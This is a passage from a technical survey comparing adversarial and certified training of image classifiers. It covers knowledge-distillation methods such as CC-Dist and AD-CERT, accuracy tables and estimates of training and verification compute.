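EDAC's advantage also depends on the schedule. With 240 epochs, it beats PGD by 6.6 points, but with 30 epochs PGD is slightly ahead. EDAC therefore seems to prevent a problem that the short schedule avoids anyway, though it does so with somewhat higher clean accuracy. (On TinyImageNet, EDAC and PGD have the same accuracy under attack, and their clean accuracy differs by a single image.)

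CTBench's long schedule suits certified training but puts adversarial training at a disadvantage. When each method uses a schedule that suits it, adversarial training reaches about 42% on CNN-7 at 8/255, and networks trained for certificates reach 36% to 37%. Tuning those networks for robustness to attacks instead of certificates raises their result to 38.44%, as the matched comparison with PGD-5 and PGD-10 showed.

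### Larger networks and more data

CNN-7 is convenient for certified training but is not the best network for adversarial training. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, multi-step training of PreActResNet18 reached 44.33% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, and 50.49% with weight averaging. De Palma found a similar benefit on TinyImageNet. After only 30 epochs, an adversarially trained PreActResNet18 had 39.98% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 50.90% clean accuracy. CNN-7 had 36.07% and 47.18% after 100 epochs.

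Certified training does not benefit in the same way. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's certified PreActResNet18 had 74.01% clean accuracy, while the certified CNN-7 had 81.55%. Their certified accuracies, 53.63% and 64.60% respectively, come from different verifiers because De Palma's branch-and-bound software did not support PreActResNet18. A stronger verifier might narrow that gap, but it could not change the clean accuracy. The loss is unsurprising because interval bounds grow quickly with depth.

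Certified networks also leave more of their capacity unused, which limits the benefit of adding neurons. Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons that are active on unaltered images. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP when the radius was large, and had better accuracy. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods did this at the larger radius, while the adversarial methods behaved much as they did on MNIST.

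The gap is wider on a larger dataset. On ImageNet scaled down to 64×64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255, De Palma's PGD-10 network had 25.34% AutoAttack accuracy and 40.30% clean accuracy. The best certified network in the same paper had 17.87% and 28.17%.

SortNet, a different kind of network, does better at 8/255. It is built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, a property called 1-Lipschitz. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 2ε, no allowed perturbation can change the answer, so certification needs no interval bounds. Melis and colleagues cite 40.39% certified accuracy for SortNet at 8/255, well above the 35% to 36% of ReLU networks. That figure slightly exceeds even the AutoAttack accuracy of the CNN-7 that De Palma and colleagues trained with PGD-10. But SortNet's clean accuracy at 8/255 is only 54.84%, and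 at 2/255 it certifies 56.94%, compared with about 65% for the best ReLU networks.

More training data may also help certified training. De Palma cites *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024) as evidence that artificially generated images improve SortNet's result at 8/255. That evidence concerns 1-Lipschitz networks. Networks trained with interval bounds might gain less, because their main difficulty is keeping the bounds small, and more images do not make IBP tighter.

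### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of the advantage of adversarial training to certified networks. Both use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN-7 whose weights stay fixed while the student trains.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. For each image it works as follows:

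1. Run the teacher on the unaltered image and record its features.
2. Attack the student, and record the student's features at the attacked image.
3. Use IBP to compute an interval for each of the student's features over the whole box.
4. Shrink each interval towards the value at the attacked image, keeping a fraction α of the distance to each end.
5. For each feature, find the end of the shrunken interval that lies further from the teacher's value, and square that distance.
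6. Add up the squares, multiply by 5 divided by the number of features, and add the result to the CC-IBP loss.

Suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 0.5, the student's value at the attacked image is 0.6, and IBP gives the interval [0.2, 2.0]. With α = 0.5, the interval shrinks to [0.4, 1.3], and the squared distance from 0.5 to the further end, 1.3, is 0.64. With α = 0.01, the interval is [0.596, 0.614] and the squared distance is 0.013. At small α the student mainly has to match the teacher under attack, while at large α it must also keep its bounds close to the teacher's features. Changing α therefore moves the imitation loss between an attack and a bound, as it does for the CC-IBP loss.

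AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, works with the class probabilities and keeps the teacher out of the bound entirely. Its loss is:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the unaltered image, student on the attacked image) + α · IBP loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The formula is MTL-IBP with an imitation term in place of the adversarial loss. The imitation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT is not strictly an expressive loss.

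The replacement gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the first term reaches zero when the student assigns the same probabilities to the attacked photograph. The cat score then leads by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The usual adversarial loss would keep pushing the two scores apart, because it falls as the lead grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother. But the IBP term still uses the plain label and keeps pushing the scores apart, so any such effect should be strongest where α is small. They set α to 0.005 on TinyImageNet, 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

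### What the teacher adds

De Palma trained six CC-Dist students per setting and compared them to networks trained with CC-IBP alone, using the same code. The table gives average AutoAttack accuracy, then clean accuracy, in percent. The values in the teacher column come from a single network.

| Setting | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Teacher (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.03 / 79.83 | 70.62 / 81.59 | 73.26 / 88.23 |
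| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.06 / 54.13 | 36.40 / 55.18 | 41.62 / 78.16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.00 / 41.31 | 32.30 / 43.86 | 34.17 / 47.18 |
| ImageNet, 64×64, 1/255 | 16.75 / 26.41 | 18.35 / 28.62 | 25.34 / 40.30 |

Distillation closes more than half of the gap in AutoAttack accuracy on TinyImageNet and more than a third on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255 it closes only 6%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Certified accuracy rises by 1.16 points on TinyImageNet and 0.92 at 2/255, but by only 0.16 at 8/255. De Palma also added distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP and found similar gains at the smaller radii but no clear gains at 8/255.

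One teacher was easier to verify than CTBench's near-zero figures, from ten images each, would suggest. De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 TinyImageNet images for the adversarially trained teacher and 32.6% for its student. The teacher started from the small-bound initialisation of Shi and colleagues, which may have helped. On CIFAR-10, the teachers' certified accuracy was only 1.2% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255.

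The next table compares the two distillation methods with MTL-IBP. Each cell gives clean, AutoAttack and certified accuracy in percent. For CTBench's MTL-IBP, the middle figure comes from a verifier's attacks instead of AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |
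| MTL-IBP, joint search | 79.10 / – / 64.61 | 51.87 / – / 35.74 | 39.75 / – / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 70.71 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 36.80 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 32.30 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT's certified accuracy as the best so far for ReLU networks. That no longer holds on TinyImageNet, where the MTL-IBP network from the joint search is 2.5 points ahead without a teacher. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads the joint search by at most half a point. The benefit of distillation is clearer for clean accuracy, which is highest with CC-Dist in all three settings.

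Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by as much as 5.4 points of certified accuracy when both use the same code and teacher. Most of that gap comes from their weak result for CC-Dist, which reached 59.80% at 2/255, whereas De Palma's six runs averaged 64.43%. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might help. In a comparison of the published results, AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy at 2/255, while CC-Dist is about two points higher in both clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

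### Does the strong attack return through the teacher?

The CC-Dist students use a one-step attack in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but De Palma trained their teachers with PGD-10. The method therefore still uses a strong attack, though only for one short training run. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher trained for 30 epochs in about 37 minutes, and the student trained for 260 epochs in about 4.6 hours. Including the teacher, CC-Dist took 17% longer to train than CC-IBP. On TinyImageNet, where the teacher trained for 100 epochs, CC-Dist took 70% longer.

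These figures leave out the search for a good teacher. De Palma trained several with different ℓ1 penalties and schedules, and kept the one whose student did best. But one teacher can train many students, and De Palma reused the same TinyImageNet teacher for several methods. Melis and colleagues avoided most of the work by downloading teachers that Mao and colleagues had published.

To become robust, a student model must train on attacked images even if its teacher is already robust. Melis and colleagues removed the bound and trained students to match the teacher on unaltered images only. At 8/255, the student had 81.32% clean accuracy but only 0.52% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. Students that matched the teacher on attacked images came within a percentage point of its robustness.

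How robust the teacher must be depends on the radius. At 2/255, De Palma tried a teacher trained without any attack. The student's clean accuracy hardly changed, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, which is worse than CC-IBP achieves with no teacher at all. (The weight on the imitation loss also differed between these runs.)

At 8/255, the teacher's robustness matters much less. When Melis and colleagues replaced CTBench's PGD network with their own, the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 35.93% to 42.55%, but the student's certified accuracy rose only from 35.21% to 35.61%. With a teacher trained without attacks, the student still reached 35.37%. Much of AD-CERT's gain at this radius must therefore come from learning probabilities instead of plain labels, and a robust teacher adds at most about half a point.

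A single-step attack might then be enough to train the teacher at 8/255. The N-FGSM network of De Palma and colleagues has 37.76% AutoAttack accuracy, which is between the accuracies of the two PGD teachers, so its student would probably do about as well as theirs. Melis and colleagues have in effect already tried this on TinyImageNet. Their teacher was CTBench's PGD network, apparently trained with a single-step attack. With that teacher, AD-CERT reached 28.19% certified accuracy, slightly more than CC-Dist did with a ten-step teacher.

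## What each method costs

The main reason to use a single-step attack is to save computation. Even with an IBP term added, an epoch of single-step training takes slightly less computation than an epoch with PGD-5 and about half as much as one with PGD-10. It is easy to lose that saving over a whole project, because certified training usually runs for more epochs and requires a search over its coefficients, and verification can take longer than training.

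### Counting passes

A rough way to compare methods is to count passes through the network for each batch of images. One pass means a forward computation of the loss followed by a backward computation of its gradient. Each attack step takes one pass, and so does the weight update on the attacked images, so PGD-k takes k + 1 passes and N-FGSM takes 2. The IBP loss adds about 2 passes, and ForwAbs adds about 1.

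| Training method | Attack | Loss at attacked images | Bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| IBP, no attack | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| N-FGSM with MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| PGD-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| PGD-5 with Exp-IBP | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

These estimates assume that every pass takes the same time, and they ignore data loading, the extra penalties some methods apply early in training, and how efficiently a GPU runs each kind of computation. By this count, a one-step attack with an IBP term takes as long as PGD-3, so it saves time only when it replaces an attack with more than three steps.

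### Measured time per epoch

De Palma and colleagues timed ten runs of each method on one machine with an Nvidia GTX 1080Ti. Each run was one epoch on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. On PreActResNet18, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP took slightly less time than PGD-5, PGD-10 took almost twice as long as PGD-5, and ForwAbs added very little time to N-FGSM. Every method ran much faster on CNN-7 and CNN-5, but the ratios between methods were similar.

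The count correctly predicts that PGD-10 takes 11/6 (about 1.8) times as long as PGD-5. But it underestimates the time Exp-IBP takes, predicting a third less than PGD-5, and overestimates the time ForwAbs takes, predicting 50% more than N-FGSM.

The first error probably arises because an attack step takes less compute than a full pass. It needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so software can skip the latter. If that saves a third of the work, PGD-5 takes the equivalent of 4.3 passes and Exp-IBP with N-FGSM takes 3.7, which is closer to the measurements. The timings of De Palma, Bunel and colleagues for losses with an IBP term also suggest that attack steps take less compute. Adding a one-step attack made training 15 to 18% longer, compared with the 33% predicted by the simple count, and going from one step to eight added about 65%, compared with a predicted 175%. Counting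 each attack step as two-thirds of a pass lowers the predictions to 22% and 127%, which are still above the measurements, so the bound and its penalties probably take more than two passes.

ForwAbs also takes little compute, in this case because its intervals start with the same width for every image, so one computation can serve a whole batch. With 128 images in a batch, this takes less than a hundredth of the work of a normal pass, provided the software does the computation only once per batch.

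The ranking of methods with similar runtimes may also change with the GPU. On the GTX 1080Ti, ELLE-A took slightly less time than Exp-IBP and much more than ForwAbs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had measured a smaller overhead for ELLE-A on an A100. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to newer GPUs, which process ELLE-A's three extra points per image faster.

### Complexity formulas and restarts

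Mao and colleagues give formulas for the training time per batch of every method in CTBench. In these formulas, T is the time for one pass, M is the number of attack steps including restarts, and K is the number of classes. For TAPS and STAPS, which divide the network, t is the time for a pass through the first part.

| Method | Time per batch |
|---|---|
| PGD, EDAC | (M + 1)T |
| IBP | 2T |
| CROWN-IBP | 4T |
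| SABR | (M + 2)T |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) |
| STAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T |

The formula for MTL-IBP seems to leave out one pass. SABR trains only on the IBP loss of its small box, but MTL-IBP also needs the loss at the attacked image, which brings the total to (M + 3)T. EDAC's formula is also too low. In four of the five settings, EDAC took about twice as long to train as PGD, presumably because its trial weight update needs extra passes. In the fifth, it took more than four times as long.

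How long TAPS takes to train depends on where the network is split, because its attacks run only on the second part. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the second part contained five ReLU layers, and TAPS took nine times as long to train as IBP. At 8/255, it contained one ReLU layer, and TAPS took three times as long.

A one-step attack saves the largest share of the time when the rest of the training step takes little time. Replacing ten attack steps with one always removes nine passes. This cuts the total from 11 passes to 2 (82%) in plain adversarial training, but from 13 to 4 (69%) in MTL-IBP, which still needs three passes to compute its two losses.

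Restarts can cancel this saving, since each one repeats the whole attack. With three random starts, a one-step attack takes three passes and MTL-IBP takes six in total, the same as PGD-5 with one start. CTBench's training times at 8/255 show little sign of the three restarts that Mao and colleagues report. PGD took 5.8 times as long as IBP, while the formulas predict 5.5 times as long with one start and 15.5 with three. MTL-IBP's time also matches the corrected formula with one start. Either the networks were trained with fewer restarts than reported, or the restarts took much less time than full attacks. SABR's ratio of 3.7 is below both of its predictions (6 and 16), so the formulas are only a rough guide.

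In these measurements, MTL-IBP, which combines a bound with an attack, trained faster than PGD only when it used fewer attack steps. At 8/255, MTL-IBP used one step to PGD's ten and trained in about a third of the time. When both used the same number of steps, MTL-IBP took 50% longer on TinyImageNet (one step) and 29% longer on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (eight steps).

### The number of epochs

Researchers studying one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 often train for 30 epochs, while those studying certified training use 160 to 260. Multiplying the passes per batch by the number of epochs gives a rough estimate of the total computation in each training run.

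| Training run on CIFAR-10 | Passes per batch | Epochs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 30 | 330 |
| IBP | 2 | 160 | 320 |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 4 | 160 | 640 |
| MTL-IBP, one step | 4 | 240 | 960 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 160 | 1,760 |

IBP training for 160 epochs takes about as much compute as PGD-10 training for 30. IBP therefore saves no compute at 24/255, where these two runs gave similar robustness.

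The products leave out the penalties of Shi and colleagues, which slow IBP and Exp-IBP training until epoch 81 of the long schedule. De Palma and colleagues used the slower early epochs for both methods when they plotted robustness against time per epoch, and IBP's runtime was still low.

Exp-IBP and ForwAbs beat PGD-5 on CNN-7 at 24/255 after 30 epochs, so they do not always need the long schedule. Pure IBP training, however, failed on PreActResNet18 with the short schedule.

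### The search for a coefficient

PGD training needs comparatively little tuning, but training with a bound requires choosing a coefficient whose best value is hard to guess. For ForwAbs, the selected values of λ span 16 orders of magnitude.

Someone with no better guess could try one value for each power of ten in that range, which takes 17 training runs. At three passes per batch, the search takes 51 passes, compared with 11 for a single PGD-10 run. Each later ForwAbs run saves eight passes, so it takes seven further networks to make up for the search. With five runs per value, which De Palma and colleagues used for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it takes 32. If ForwAbs adds almost no time to N-FGSM, as the timings suggest, these numbers fall to 4 and 19 networks.

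Exp-IBP has a wider range to search than other methods. Its selected α ranged from 0.002 to 0.75, a factor of 375, while ELLE-A's coefficient ranged from 1,000 to 6,000, a factor of six. Each candidate value also needs testing with a strong attack. A 50-step attack on 10,000 validation images takes 500,000 gradient computations, the same number as ten passes over the CIFAR-10 training set, which adds about a sixth to the computation of a 30-epoch N-FGSM run.

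Searches for certified networks are larger because they tune many settings together. The table gives the Nvidia H100 GPU hours that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports for Kaulen and colleagues' 300-network searches and for branch and bound on the selected networks.

| Setting and method | Tuning (hours) | Verification (hours) | Networks verified |
|---|---|---|---|
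| CIFAR-10, 2/255: IBP | 96 | 226 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: MTL-IBP | 237 | 1,311 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | 159 | 494 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: MTL-IBP | 340 | 391 | 12 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: IBP | 758 | 408 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: MTL-IBP | 1,577 | 208 | 2 |

Halving the number of trials worsens some results more than others. Kaulen and colleagues measured the area under each Pareto front, where a larger area means a better front. After half the trials, the area was 1.4% smaller than its final value for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 8.4% smaller for SABR on TinyImageNet.

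They also varied only α in MTL-IBP, trying 20 values from 10⁻⁶ to 1 and taking all other settings from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues. At 8/255 the full search did about as well as these 20 runs, and at 2/255 it found better networks. Twenty runs take much less compute than 300, but they start from settings that experts had already tuned.

Both searches used test accuracy to evaluate networks. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the full search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images held out for validation, it found worse networks at both radii in nearly every case. A search that doesn't use the test images is therefore likely to give lower accuracy than the published figures for the same amount of computation.

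### The cost of certificates

Anyone who needs certificates must also verify the trained network. The next table gives the training and verification times that Mao and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, converted to hours. They used different GPUs at the two radii, so only times at the same radius are comparable.

| Method | Training, 2/255 | Verification, 2/255 | Training, 8/255 | Verification, 8/255 |
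|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.8 | – | 17.8 | – |
| IBP | 3.3 | 36 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| SABR | 6.7 | 44 | 11.4 | 18 |
| MTL-IBP | 10.0 | 75 | 6.1 | 16 |

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, verification takes 75 of the 85 hours. Training with a one-step attack instead of an eight-step one would save about four hours, based on the 65% difference that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues measured. This is only 5% of the total, so the choice of attack should depend on accuracy.

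Most of the verification time goes to images the verifier never decides. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 0.61 percentage points below its accuracy under attack, which leaves 61 of the 10,000 test images undecided. At the limit of 1,000 seconds each, these images take 61,000 seconds, or about 17 hours, which accounts for essentially all of the reported time. The same calculation also roughly matches the reported times for the other certified methods at this radius.

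Reducing the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the verification time of the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, and that of the eleven SABR networks from 1,585 hours to 227. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as more than a tenfold saving, but these figures give a factor of between six and seven, because images that take less than 100 seconds take the same time under either limit. Verification with the shorter limit still identified most of the best networks, though it certified somewhat fewer images. On TinyImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds, which cut the time for MTL-IBP from 208 hours to 119.

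A second verifier adds little. Mao and colleagues ran two branch-and-bound verifiers on the same networks, and the two gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

Skipping branch and bound saves much more compute, but it changes which training method is best. Mao and colleagues also verified their networks at 2/255 with IBP and with CROWN-IBP, which gives tighter bounds than IBP and still takes little compute. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

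| Training method | Verified with IBP | Verified with CROWN-IBP | Verified with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy with branch and bound and the lowest with either fast verifier. IBP or CROWN-IBP is therefore the better training choice at this radius for someone who can run only a fast verifier, even though their certified accuracy with branch and bound is about eight points lower than MTL-IBP's. Verification time matters even more if the system has to certify new images in use. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, branch and bound took 47 seconds per image on average for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, while an IBP check takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

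Someone who needs only robustness to attacks can skip verification and just test the finished network with a strong attack such as AutoAttack. If the training attack works without the bound, they can also omit the bound, which saves two passes per training step and the search for α or λ. If they need the bound to prevent catastrophic overfitting, they still have to do that search, but they can judge each candidate by its accuracy under attack, without running a verifier.
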